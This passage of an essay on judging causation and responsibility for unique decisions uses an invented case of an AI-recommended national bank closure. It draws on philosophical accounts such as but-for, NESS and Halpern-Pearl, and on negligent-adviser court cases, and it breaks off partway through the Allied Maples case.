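# Judging one-off high-stakes decisions, and AI advice on them, when no statistical comparison exists

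## Why a single decision is hard to judge

Causal attribution means working out what caused a particular outcome, as a court does when it asks whether a drug made a patient ill, or a historian does when she asks why a government fell. Medicine and the social sciences can answer many causal questions well by comparing people who get a treatment with similar people who do not. The difference between the two groups shows what the treatment does.

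Some decisions have no similar cases to compare them with. For example, a government might close every bank in the country during a panic, in circumstances that will not recur, and people will want to know afterwards whether it worked. Public authorities now also take recommendations from AI systems, which raises the question of whether the recommendation deserves any credit or blame for the outcome.

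### Two kinds of causal claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) opens with two sentences that look alike, "The drought caused the famine" and "Drowsy driving causes crashes." The first is about an actual cause (philosophers also write "token cause"), which is a particular event that caused another on a particular occasion. The second is a general causal claim about what a kind of event tends to cause, and doesn't refer to any particular crash.

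An event can cause an outcome that events of its kind don't generally cause. Someone reaches for his cigarettes, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. The reaching caused the stain, but reaching for cigarettes doesn't generally cause carpet stains. Similarly, a golfer's ball can hit a tree and bounce into the hole, although hitting trees is a poor way to get a hole-in-one. A general claim can also be true without any instances. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one. So knowing whether bank closures generally stop runs doesn't settle whether one particular closure did.

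Philosophers disagree about whether general causal claims or claims about single cases are more basic. David Hume and John Stuart Mill thought that one event causes another because events of that kind regularly go together. David Lewis treated general claims as generalisations about single cases, and Eells thought that neither kind rests on the other. If Hume was right, a closure can have ended a run only if some wider regularity connects the two, so anyone judging one closure would seem to need facts about other events. It is less obvious why they would need those facts if he was wrong.

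Scientists, like lawyers and historians, are interested in single events. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) lists actual causes that scientists have looked for, starting with the cause of the dinosaurs' extinction.

### Before the decision and after it

People ask one kind of causal question before they act and another after they see the result. Mill distinguished the two in 1843, and statisticians now call them the "effects of causes" and the "causes of effects". *The Probability of Causation* (2017) gives the example of Ann, who has a headache. When deciding whether to take an aspirin, she wants to know what aspirin does to headaches. Once she has taken it and the headache has gone, she may wonder whether the aspirin was the reason.

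The later question is harder, even though the facts are known by then. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) uses a lawsuit to explain why. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had done so in the women whose cases served as tests. The court found the first claim unproven at the three lower doses and left it open for the highest, 80 mg. In the two test cases, it found no proof that Lipitor had caused the diabetes.

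Suppose a woman took the 80 mg dose for three years and developed diabetes. Both events are known, but as Dawid and Musio point out, the relation between them is uncertain. On the usual legal understanding, whether the drug caused her diabetes depends on a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody can observe what would have happened if she had never taken the drug.

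Researchers have mostly responded by studying what a chosen action will do rather than why something happened. *Causality and Statistical Learning* (2010) grants that questions about why something happened are often more interesting and motivate much, perhaps most, of social science. Research on the effects of a chosen action is narrower, but researchers can actually do it.

### What a comparison group supplies

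In an invented example, a researcher takes 1,000 people with headaches and gives aspirin to 500 of them, chosen at random. Within an hour, 400 of those 500 feel better, compared with 250 of the 500 who took nothing. The recovery rate is 80% with aspirin and 50% without it, and since only chance decided who took it, the aspirin is very probably the reason for the difference. The people who took nothing are the comparison group, used to estimate what would have happened to the aspirin-takers without aspirin.

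The trial measures only the average effect of aspirin. Ann took aspirin and recovered, but half of the people who didn't take it also recovered, and we can't tell from the trial whether she would have recovered without it.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the difficulty its standard form. Take any unit *u*, which might be a patient, a school or a country. It has two potential outcomes: $Y_t(u)$ if it gets the treatment and $Y_c(u)$ if it gets the alternative. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference

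$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

and nobody can observe it, because whoever treats the unit loses the chance to see it untreated. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

He saw two general ways around this problem. The statistical approach estimates the average effect over a population instead of the effect on a single unit. This is the average outcome with the treatment minus the average outcome without it, and the two averages can come from different units. The other approach, which he called scientific, relies on things staying the same. If you turn a light switch on and then off, you seem to have seen both outcomes for one room, provided that nothing else was making the light flicker.

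Neither approach appears to work for a unique decision. With only one country and one closure, there are no untreated countries to average over. And nobody can recreate the panic and leave the banks open this time, because the depositors now remember the closure.

### The bank closure

One invented case will be the example throughout. A country is in the middle of a bank run. Depositors fear that the banks will fail, so they are withdrawing their money, which pushes the banks closer to failing. An AI system recommends that the government close all the banks for seven days, and the finance minister orders the closure. When the banks reopen, the run is over.

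Two more facts complicate the story. The governor of the central bank had also favoured closure, and a foreign loan was announced on day three, while the banks were still shut.

Was the AI system right? People who ask this are usually asking several things at once, and it helps to pull them apart.

1. Did the decision cause the outcome? Perhaps the closure ended the run. Perhaps the loan did, or the panic would have burned out anyway.
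2. Did the recommendation cause the decision? The minister may have been ready to close the banks on the governor's word.
3. Was the recommendation good when the system gave it? This depends on the information available at the time, whatever happened later.
4. Who is responsible?

Almost any combination of answers is possible. The closure may have ended the run even though the minister had decided on it before reading the recommendation, so the advice had no effect. Or the advice may have persuaded the minister but been reckless, and the closure worked only by luck.

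Even the question about the outcome may have more than one answer, because, as Holland argues, a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. A seven-day bank closure could be compared with leaving the banks open, closing them for three days, or capping withdrawals, and it might turn out better than some of these and worse than others. Dawid and Musio describe the same problem with Lipitor, where one can ask whether the illness came from taking 80 mg instead of 40, or from taking the drug for three years instead of two.

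A legal system can assign responsibility for a decision without settling any of the other questions about it. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, writes that in the United Kingdom the public authority remains legally responsible for a decision an official makes with AI assistance, even if the system materially influenced the result. Huq argues that the authority's existing duty to inform itself before deciding should also cover the suitability and reliability of the system. If responsibility stays with the authority, the minister's side answers for the closure whether or not the recommendation changed anything.

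Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, suspect there may be little difference between an AI system that makes decisions and one that gives crucial advice, particularly if its operators cannot understand how it represents the financial system. They ask who is accountable in either case, and consider this a difficult question.

### The sceptical argument

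A short argument leads to the conclusion that nobody can ever credit or blame the system in a case like this.

1. To credit or blame a decision or a recommendation, one has to know what would have happened otherwise.
2. To know what would have happened otherwise, one needs comparable cases.
3. A unique decision has no comparable cases.

So nobody can ever credit or blame a unique recommendation.

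The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise, and there is some reason to accept each of them.

We ask what would have happened otherwise because we naturally expect a cause to change the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes Lewis as saying that we think of a cause "as something that makes a difference", by which he meant a difference from what would have happened without it. If the run would have ended that week even with the banks open, it is hard to see what the closure contributed, let alone the recommendation.

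The demand for comparable cases draws on the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that a single unit shows at most one of its potential outcomes, so researchers need to observe several units. But it says that precise and credible conclusions about one unit are impossible only "without additional assumptions or information", and Holland warned his readers not to conclude, from the impossibility of observing an effect, that nothing can be known about it. The sceptic has to draw that conclusion about unique decisions, which goes further than the statistics do.

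Financial crises are a good example of uniqueness. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which the typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. They say the crises share broad weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing by banks, but differ in the details that an authority has to act on. They think this is almost inevitable, because supervisors would have prevented a crisis they could see coming.

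An obvious objection is that governments have closed banks before, and one closure looks almost exactly like the invented one. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, describes it. After a month-long run on American banks, President Franklin Roosevelt shut all of them from Monday, March 6, 1933, at first for four days and then for three more. When banks reopened on March 13, depositors stood in line to put their money back.

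Three weeks before Roosevelt closed the nation's banks, the governor of Michigan closed his state's banks to prevent the failure of a large Detroit bank, and set off the panic he was trying to avoid. Between February 8 and March 8, currency held by the public grew by $1.78 billion, more than 30%. Is the invented case more like Michigan's closure or Roosevelt's, which was followed by calm?

Answering that requires knowing why the national closure turned out well, which people have disputed ever since. Some contemporaries thought the shock of the closure broke the hysteria. Others credited Roosevelt's radio address the night before the reopening. The economists Temin and Wigmore dismissed the closure as unimportant and tied the recovery in share prices to Roosevelt's inflationary policies. Silber credits an emergency law that Congress passed during the closure. Together with the Federal Reserve's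 promise of unlimited currency, the law amounted to a full guarantee of deposits in the reopened banks. He also calls the closure "a unique event" in American financial history. The sceptic can fairly say that the best available comparison is another single case with the same problem.

None of the three premises is about machines. If the argument is sound, it counts equally against the governor's advice and against the claim that Roosevelt ended the panic of 1933.

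### Advice that nobody can check

Historians can perhaps accept this, but it is more serious for people who oversee AI systems, because they may have little else to go on. Ideally they would check a recommendation before anyone acted on it, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors by looking at their outputs alone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement errs in systematic ways. The paper is about research on making AI systems safe, but advice on a bank run seems to fit the description.

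Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields, later experiments or outcomes reveal the mistakes that reviewers miss. But if the sceptic is right, an overseer who could not judge the recommendation for a one-off decision when it arrived cannot judge it from the results either.

This question already arises in practice, as in the dispute over an AI-enabled targeting system after the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. People will form a view of these systems whether or not the evidence supports one. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect AI systems to earn trust on simple tasks and then be given harder ones until they are no longer fit for the job. They also expect reliability to be lowest for the most important decisions, since every crisis differs from the ones in the data. A minister who has watched a run end after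 taking a system's advice will probably listen to it in the next crisis, even if the foreign loan alone ended the run.

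## The but-for test and the cases it gets wrong

The sceptic's first premise is that nobody can credit or blame a decision without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Lawyers use much the same idea in the but-for test, which an event passes if the outcome would not have happened without it. The closure passes if the run would have continued with the banks open.

The but-for test works well for most events, but it goes wrong when two events could each have produced the outcome, as when a minister has two advisers who both favour closure.

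### The test in philosophy and in law

David Lewis gave the best-known philosophical version of the test in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone. On his account, the statement "If the AI system had recommended nothing, the banks would have stayed open" is true if some world where the system recommends nothing and the banks stay open is more similar to ours than any world where it recommends nothing and they close. When two events both happened and the second would not have happened without the first, Lewis said the second causally depends on the first.

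To judge closeness, Lewis normally kept history the same until just before the event, changed the event with as small a departure as possible, and let history continue from there. So we keep the panic, the minister and the governor, and delete only the recommendation. This rules out arguing that the system would have stayed silent only in a milder panic, that the minister would have left the banks open in a milder panic, and that the closure therefore depended on the recommendation. Lewis called this kind of reasoning backtracking. It would make the recommendation look like a cause of the closure even if the panic had produced both of them separately.

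Often nobody can say that an outcome definitely would not have happened without the event. Perhaps there was a one in ten chance that the minister would have closed the banks unprompted. Lewis later allowed for this by asking whether the outcome would have been much less likely without the event.

The legal test has the same content. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls it perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, which are civil claims over wrongful injury. A philosopher can stipulate what would have happened, but a court needs proof. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must prove it on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Imagine a shopkeeper who went bankrupt during the seven days and sues over the recommendation. If the court thinks it 51% likely that the banks would have stayed open without the recommendation,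 the shopkeeper has proved this part of the case. At 49% the claim normally fails, although courts have special rules for some causes that nobody can prove.

### Compared with what?

As with the closure, the verdict on the recommendation depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose the minister would close the banks on the governor's advice alone, but trusts the AI system more and would have kept them open if it had advised against closing. The recommendation fails the test if the alternative is no advice from the system, because the governor's advice would have been enough, but it passes if the alternative is the opposite advice. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about this minister and still give different answers because they chose different alternatives.

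Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, states the test so that an event passes if at least one alternative to it would have changed the outcome. The result then depends heavily on which alternatives the analyst lists. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, discuss soldiers who hear a sergeant and a major both order them to march. If the only options are "march" and no order, the analyst cannot express that the soldiers obey the major when orders conflict. The list must also include a different order. Similarly, a list of possible advice that contains only "close the banks" and silence is missing the option of different advice.

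One way to choose the list of alternatives is to include whatever the person or system could actually have done. Halpern's 2014 paper takes an example from the legal scholar Richard Wright in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause the injury. The second discharge matters only if the first could have been smaller, say 4 units. Halpern suggests asking what the first defendant controlled. With an on-off switch, the only alternative to 15 units is none, but with a valve, 4 units is a fair comparison. By the same reasoning, if the minister had asked the system "Should I close the banks, yes or no?", the natural alternative to a yes is a no. If the system only raises alarms, the natural alternative to an alarm is silence.

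The test's result also depends on how the outcome is described. Suppose the foreign loan would have ended the run by itself, but only on day ten. Then the closure fails the test for "the run ended" but passes it for "the run ended by day seven." Anyone who dislikes a result can try describing the outcome so precisely that any change in its timing or manner would make it a different outcome. Lewis rejected this as a general policy because it counts too many things as causes. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, for example, eating dinner would count as a cause of the poisoned person's death.

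The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gave a similar example, in which rain in December stops a forest from burning in January, so it burns in February instead. The rain caused the delay, but few people would say it caused the fire. It seems best to state the comparison in the claim. If the evidence supports only a difference of three days, the claim should be that closing the banks, rather than leaving them open, ended the run three days sooner.

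### Two advisers who agree

The but-for test can fail even when everyone agrees on the alternative and the outcome. This is clearest in structural equations, which state how each variable depends on the others.

Let $A$ be 1 if the AI system recommends closure and 0 if it recommends nothing. Let $G$ be 1 if the governor recommends closure and 0 if not, and let $M$ be 1 if the minister closes the banks. Suppose that either adviser is enough to persuade the minister:

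$$M = A \text{ or } G$$

The equation works in one direction only. $A$ and $G$ determine $M$, but if soldiers had shut the banks by force, we could infer nothing about the advice from that. To find out what would have happened without the AI's recommendation, we set $A$ to 0, leave the other equations unchanged and recalculate $M$.

So far we know that the governor favoured closure, but not what else the governor did. In one version of the story, the governor and the system both recommend closure.

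| | $A$ | $G$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the AI's advice | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the governor's advice | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is called overdetermination, where two events occur and each is enough on its own to cause the outcome. Neither adviser passes the but-for test, although the banks would have stayed open if both had kept quiet. Likewise, when a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote passes the test, so by this test no vote helped the candidate win.

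Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about such cases, so he declined to test theories on them. An inquiry into a disastrous closure would still have to reach a judgement, because otherwise each adviser could escape blame by pointing to the other.

In the other version, the governor speaks up only if the AI system does not, so $G = \text{not } A$.

| | $A$ | $G$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
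| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without the AI's advice | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This is preemption, where one event produces the outcome but a backup would have produced it otherwise. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, use a case with the same equations, in which an assassin poisons a drink that a second assassin would otherwise have poisoned. People readily judge that the first assassin killed the victim, and that the minister closed the banks because of the AI's advice, since nobody else had given any. But the advice fails the but-for test, because without it the governor would have spoken and the banks would still have closed.

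Lewis dealt with this by looking for a chain of events, each depending on the one before. Suppose the recommendation led an official to draft a closure order, which the minister then signed. The draft depended on the recommendation. The closure depended on the draft, because the governor had already decided to keep quiet by the time the draft reached the minister, and if the draft had vanished at that point, nobody would have been asking for closure. The recommendation therefore counts as a cause of the closure.

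The chain of dependence breaks if the backup is already on its way, as when the governor has posted a letter recommending closure that arrives an hour after the minister signs. If the recommendation or the draft were removed at any point, the letter would still arrive and the minister would still close the banks, so the closure didn't depend on any of the steps that led to it. Philosophers call this late preemption, and their usual example is two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock smashes it just before Billy's would have.

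Lewis tried again in 2000 with a theory based on whether, when and how one event affects another. Critics replied that under this theory far too many things count as causes, including Bennett's December rain.

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Legal scholars have their own fix for the but-for test. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and Wright worked it out in more detail as the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set." As Halpern's 2014 paper explains it, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that actually occurred and were together enough for the outcome, and the rest of the set would not be enough without it.

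When the AI and the governor both advised the minister to close the banks, the NESS test lets us consider a set that contains the AI's recommendation and background facts, such as the minister's power to close banks, but leaves out the governor's advice. That set was enough for the closure, and without the recommendation it would not have been. The recommendation was therefore a cause, and the same steps show that the governor's advice was one too. The but-for test misses this because it removes only the recommendation and keeps everything else that happened, including the governor's advice, which was also enough for the closure.

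Preemption is harder. The AI's recommendation passes as before, and the governor's advice cannot be a cause because the governor never gave any. But the governor's readiness to give it was real, and it was enough by itself to ensure the closure, because the governor would have recommended closing the banks if the system had not. So the readiness seems to pass as well, which is wrong, since the governor did nothing.

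Halpern makes a similar complaint with a story that Wright discusses. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking seem to be enough for her death, so Claire's act passes the test even though the bullet killed Pamela. Wright answered that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient, because she dies either way. Once we add one condition, it is also hard to know which others the set should include, such as that Pamela wasn't immune or that nobody gave her an antidote.

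Wright's test doesn't define "sufficient", and Halpern thinks a definition will require structural equations. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) uses such equations to offer a definition of causation inspired by Wright's test. The other main repair to the but-for test is an earlier definition by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The two definitions agree under conditions that hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered.

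### Holding the other facts fixed

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2000) start from two fires advancing on a house. Fire A arrives first and burns it down, but fire B would have done so otherwise. The loss of the house therefore doesn't depend on fire A, but it would if fire B had never started. They proposed applying the but-for test under suppositions of this kind.

Without some limit on what we may suppose, though, fire B would also count as a cause, since we could just as easily suppose that fire A never started. Halpern and Pearl changed the limit more than once. The 2015 version, which Halpern calls the modified definition, allows other variables to be held fixed, but only at the values they actually had. Under this definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

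1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. For some choice of other variables, holding them at their actual values and changing the event makes the outcome fail to happen.
3. No smaller part of the event would do. (Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing could be the cause of a forest fire.)

In symbols, the second condition is

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\;\neg\varphi$$

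Here $X$ is the candidate cause, $x'$ is some alternative value for it, $W$ is the group of variables held fixed at their actual values $w$, and $\neg\varphi$ means that the outcome does not happen. If nothing is held fixed, this is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is also a cause here.

In the preemption case, the actual values were $A = 1$, $G = 0$ and $M = 1$. If we hold $G$ at 0, because the governor in fact said nothing, and set $A$ to 0, then $M = 0 \text{ or } 0 = 0$ and the banks stay open, so the AI's recommendation was an actual cause of the closure.

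The governor's readiness, which caused trouble for the NESS test, doesn't qualify as a cause. We call it $R$, so that $G = R \text{ and not } A$. If we set $R$ to 0, the AI system still recommends closure and the minister still closes the banks, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

When both advisers spoke, $A$ and $G$ were both 1. Setting only $A$ to 0 doesn't prevent the closure, because $G$ is 1 whether or not we hold it there. The same is true of setting only $G$ to 0. Setting both to 0 keeps the banks open, and since neither change is enough alone, the pair meets the third condition. The two recommendations together are the cause of the closure, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause."

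Under the earlier versions, each recommendation was a cause by itself, because we could suppose that the governor had said nothing even though the governor had spoken. Halpern grants that this may be an advantage of the original version. The modified definition has the advantage of distinguishing this case from one where the minister would act only if both advisers agreed, in which each recommendation passes the but-for test by itself. I doubt the label matters much in practice, since Halpern also proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the earlier ones.

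The definition can fail to count a weak contributor as a cause. Halpern imagines two companies that dump pollutant into a river, 100 kilograms from company A and 60 from company B, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, the two together are the cause. If it takes 80, only company A is, because company B's 60 kilograms made no difference and were not enough alone. The law would typically count company B as a contributor, and Halpern isn't sure what the right answer is. A similar problem would arise for a governor whose advice the minister welcomed but would never have acted on without other reasons.

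### One half each

Being a cause is all or nothing under these definitions. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of degree. They count the smallest number of other things, $k$, that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. The event's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and an event that is not a cause gets 0. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote was already decisive, so $k = 0$ and each has degree 1. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each gets 1/6.

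When both advisers recommended closure, the closure would have depended on the AI's recommendation only if the governor had stayed silent. That is one change, so $k = 1$ and the recommendation's degree of responsibility is one half. The governor's advice also has a degree of one half.

These numbers add up to 1 here, but they are not shares, since the eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6. The numbers also don't measure influence. If either the AI system or the governor would have been enough alone, each gets one half, even if the minister trusted the AI system completely and thought the governor barely good enough. Halpern calls the definition "admittedly a naive definition" and considers giving some variables more weight, but somebody would then have to choose the weights.

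The degree is less settled in cases of preemption. Holding the governor silent keeps $G$ at its actual value, which counts as no change, so the AI's recommendation has degree 1. But this supposes that the governor would stay silent even if the AI did, and we said that the governor would have spoken up. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem with Suzy and Billy, where giving Suzy degree 1 means supposing that Billy throws and misses, although his aim is perfect. If we rule out such suppositions, we have to suppose that the governor was never ready to speak, which is one change, so the degree falls to one half.

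Uncertainty can go into the calculation too. Suppose an investigator thinks three stories equally likely: the AI system was the only adviser and there was no backup, both advisers spoke, or the minister had decided before reading any advice. The recommendation's degree is 1 in the first story, one half in the second and 0 in the third, so the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

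Chockler and Halpern call this kind of average the degree of blame when it uses the agent's probabilities from before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if none of them knows who has the live bullets, and each thinks all ten are equally likely to have them, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

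### Warnings never given

Advisers can also do harm by staying silent. Suppose an AI system had monitored deposits for weeks before the run without warning anyone, and a warning would have let the central bank calm depositors in time. The run would not have happened but for the AI system's silence, so the silence passes the test.

Unfortunately, the but-for test also counts everybody else's silence as a cause. A retired economist, a foreign newspaper or another AI system that nobody had connected to the banks' data could also have raised the alarm. Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with flowers that die while their owner is on holiday. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, so the test counts both people's failure to do so as a cause.

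Lewis accepted the result. He held that the Queen's failure to water the flowers is a cause of their death, and that saying so sounds absurd only because there is normally no reason to mention it. Others, including Helen Beebee and Michael Moore, have argued that when a neighbour doesn't water the flowers in a hot, dry spell, the weather is a cause of their death but the neighbour's negligence is not. A third group would count the gardener's failure as a cause but not the Queen's, because watering the flowers was the gardener's job.

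Halpern's 2014 paper develops the third view with the example of a hospital with 100 doctors. One of them is assigned to a sick boy and forgets to treat him, and the other 99 don't treat him either. The natural answer is that only the assigned doctor caused the boy to go untreated. An analyst can get this answer by leaving the other 99 out of the model and treating what they do as background, or by including all 100 and ranking situations by how normal they are. Doctors normally treat only the patients assigned to them. A situation in which the boy's own doctor treats him is therefore more normal than what happened, which makes it a fair comparison, but a situation in which another doctor treats him isn't.

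On this approach, whether the AI system's silence helped to cause the run depends on what people had installed it to do. The law can supply the standard for what counts as normal. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a fatal crash. A court could judge the belt a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal requirement, but would otherwise blame the circumstances of the crash. Likewise, the system's silence was a departure from what was normal if a contract required it to flag unusual withdrawals, but not if it was a general-purpose chatbot that nobody had asked about the banks.

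### Who chooses the variables?

The main objection to all this is that the analyst seems to have too much control over the answer.

Go back to the governor's letter, which arrived an hour after the minister signed. If we write $M = A \text{ or } G$ and stop there, we get overdetermination, and the governor's advice comes out as part of the cause even though the minister hadn't read it. To get the right answer we need another variable, $N$, for whether the minister closed the banks on the governor's advice alone:

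$$N = G \text{ and not } A, \qquad M = A \text{ or } N$$

If we now hold $N$ at its actual value of 0 and remove the AI's recommendation, the banks stay open. The recommendation is therefore a cause, but the letter is not.

But someone could add the same variable to the version where both advisers spoke at once. The equations would still be true, and $N$ would still be 0, since the minister had heard from both. In this model the AI's recommendation is the only cause of the closure, and the governor's advice isn't part of any cause. That would help the governor's lawyer, but a lawyer for the system's developer could get the opposite result by adding a variable for whether the minister acted on the system's advice alone. Halpern describes this effect using a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist, and considers it desirable because the choice of variables shows what the analyst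 cares about.

Halpern and Pearl had likewise called the dependence on a model "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it moves the argument to the question of which model better represents the world. Their critics can fairly ask how to settle that question. Halpern and Hitchcock give the fullest reply in their 2011 paper. They agree that the choice of variables is partly subjective, and that judgements of actual causation are therefore partly subjective too. But once someone has chosen the variables, the equations depend on facts, such as whether the minister would have acted on the governor's word alone.

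One way they suggest to attack a bad choice is to keep adding variables and see whether the verdict changes. If it keeps changing, a lawyer has good reason to reject any single model in the series, while a verdict that stops changing deserves more trust. The governor's lawyer does badly on this test, because adding the mirror-image variable, for closing the banks on the system's advice alone, makes the governor's advice a cause again.

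A claim of preemption also needs a variable whose value depends on which rival was the real cause. In court, this might be the side of the body a bullet entered. For the letter, it could be the time on the minister's signature. This seems to me the most useful part of the reply, because an investigator can use it to work out what evidence to look for.

Even correct equations may not be enough to identify a cause. Suppose the depositors had already calmed down and stopped withdrawing when the minister closed the banks. Let $D$ be 1 if they had calmed down and $C$ be 1 if the banks closed. The run is over if either is true, so the equation is $D \text{ or } C$, the same as for two advisers who agree. Under the modified definition, the closure is therefore part of the cause of the run's end, although most people would say it did nothing to end the run.

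Halpern and Hitchcock discuss the same structure in a story about a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. Because people judge the two cases differently even though the equations match, they conclude that causation involves something besides equations, and they add the ranking by normality. An analyst may then test a cause only against situations at least as normal as what actually happened. The ranking also explains how people can agree about all the equations but disagree about the cause, since they may have different views of what is normal.

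That explains the disagreement but doesn't end it, and Halpern admits that the ranking makes a model harder to justify, because an analyst can defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking. The ranking also makes it harder to answer the sceptic, because normality depends partly on how often things happen, as well as on moral rules and conventions. To decide whether continued panic was a normal enough alternative to the calm, we would want to know whether bank runs usually burn out, and the sceptic's second premise was that we need other cases to know general facts like that.

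### Causes that made no difference

In the preemption case, we know that without the AI's recommendation the governor would have spoken and the minister would still have closed the banks. The recommendation was nevertheless a cause of the closure. So the fact that an outcome would have happened anyway is not enough to deny a recommendation credit or blame, and the first premise is wrong if it means that a cause must change the outcome.

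The sceptic can still make the weaker objection that this reasoning relies on counterfactuals, because to show that the recommendation was a cause we had to know that the minister would have left the banks open if nobody had recommended closing them. That is true, but the original premise demanded more. Suppose the governor said nothing and has since died, and nobody can find out whether the governor would have recommended closure if no one else had. If the governor would have, this was preemption, and the recommendation was a cause under the modified definition. If not, the recommendation passes the but-for test. We can therefore know that the recommendation caused the closure without knowing whether the banks would have closed anyway.

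A government deciding whether to keep paying for the system, however, does need to know what would have happened without it, because it wants to know what the system added. If the governor would have given the same advice for free, the system may have added nothing.

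## When advice counts as a cause of the decision taken on it

An AI system that recommends closing the banks can affect the run only through the minister. Anyone who credits the system with ending the run therefore has to show both that its recommendation led the minister to close the banks and that closing them ended the run.

Courts have a lot of experience judging the first link, because clients who lose money on a deal often sue the professional who advised them. Most of these deals happen only once, so nobody can repeat them with better advice and compare the results.

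In these lawsuits, judges normally compare the advice the client got with competent advice, rather than with no advice. If the government sued the AI system's developer over the closure, the court would ask what the minister would have done with competent advice.

### What the client would have done

Michael Viner and Deborah Raffin Viner founded the audiobook company Dove Audio. In 1997 they sold much of their stock for more than $3 million and agreed to leave. Their lawyer, Charles Sweet, led them to believe that the exit agreement protected them in several ways that it did not. For example, they thought they would be free to compete with Dove if it stopped making the payments it owed them. A jury awarded them about $13.3 million, which an appeal court cut to $8.1 million.

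The Viners had not tried to prove that the buyer would have accepted better terms. The appeal court thought they didn't need to, since a negotiation can end in so many ways that a jury would have to consider an almost endless list of what-ifs. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the Supreme Court of California disagreed and reversed the judgment. It held that clients must show that, without the bad advice, they would more likely than not have got a better deal, or have been better off with no deal. (It kept an exception for overdetermination.)

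The court reasoned that every causal claim requires comparing what happened with what might have happened instead, whether the lawyer was handling a trial or a sale. It also said that difficulty of proof is no reason to make lawyers pay for losses that good advice would not have prevented. The Viners had complained that only the buyer, now their opponent, could say what it would have accepted. The court replied that they could use circumstantial evidence.

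The appeal court's worry is close to the sceptic's, and the Supreme Court of California treated it as an ordinary problem of evidence. But requiring clients to prove what would have happened doesn't show that they can, and many may lose because they can't.

Clients are in a stronger position when the question is what they themselves would have done. Frank Perry was a retired miner whose work with vibrating tools had damaged his hands. In 1999 his solicitors, Raleys, settled his compensation claim for £11,600. They failed to advise him properly about a further award for miners who now needed help with jobs such as gardening and washing the car. He later sued them for the £17,300 he said he had lost.

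Raleys admitted negligence shortly before the trial, but denied that its negligence had cost Perry anything. The trial judge agreed with Raleys, because he didn't believe Perry could have made an honest claim. Perry's medical records from the time contained no complaint about the use of his hands, and photographs showed him fishing when he said he had given it up. The Court of Appeal thought the judge should not have investigated this so fully, and it awarded Perry £14,556. In *Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019), the UK Supreme Court restored the judge's decision.

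The court held that a client must prove on the balance of probabilities what he would have done with competent advice. It considered this fair because the client is usually best placed to give evidence about it, and the adviser's mistake doesn't normally make it harder to prove. The result is all or nothing, so a client who narrowly proves the point suffers no deduction for the chance that he would have done nothing.

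### What other people would have done

The UK Supreme Court took its rule from *Allied Maples Group Ltd v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a decision of the Court of Appeal in England. Allied Maples, a furniture retailer, was buying shops from the Gillow group. To get four of them, it had to buy a whole company, which could still be liable for rent on properties it had leased and then passed on to others. A draft contract included a promise by Gillow that no such liabilities existed. Gillow's lawyers deleted it, and Allied Maples' solicitors never explained the danger. Three of the later tenants failed, and Allied Maples faced substantial losses.

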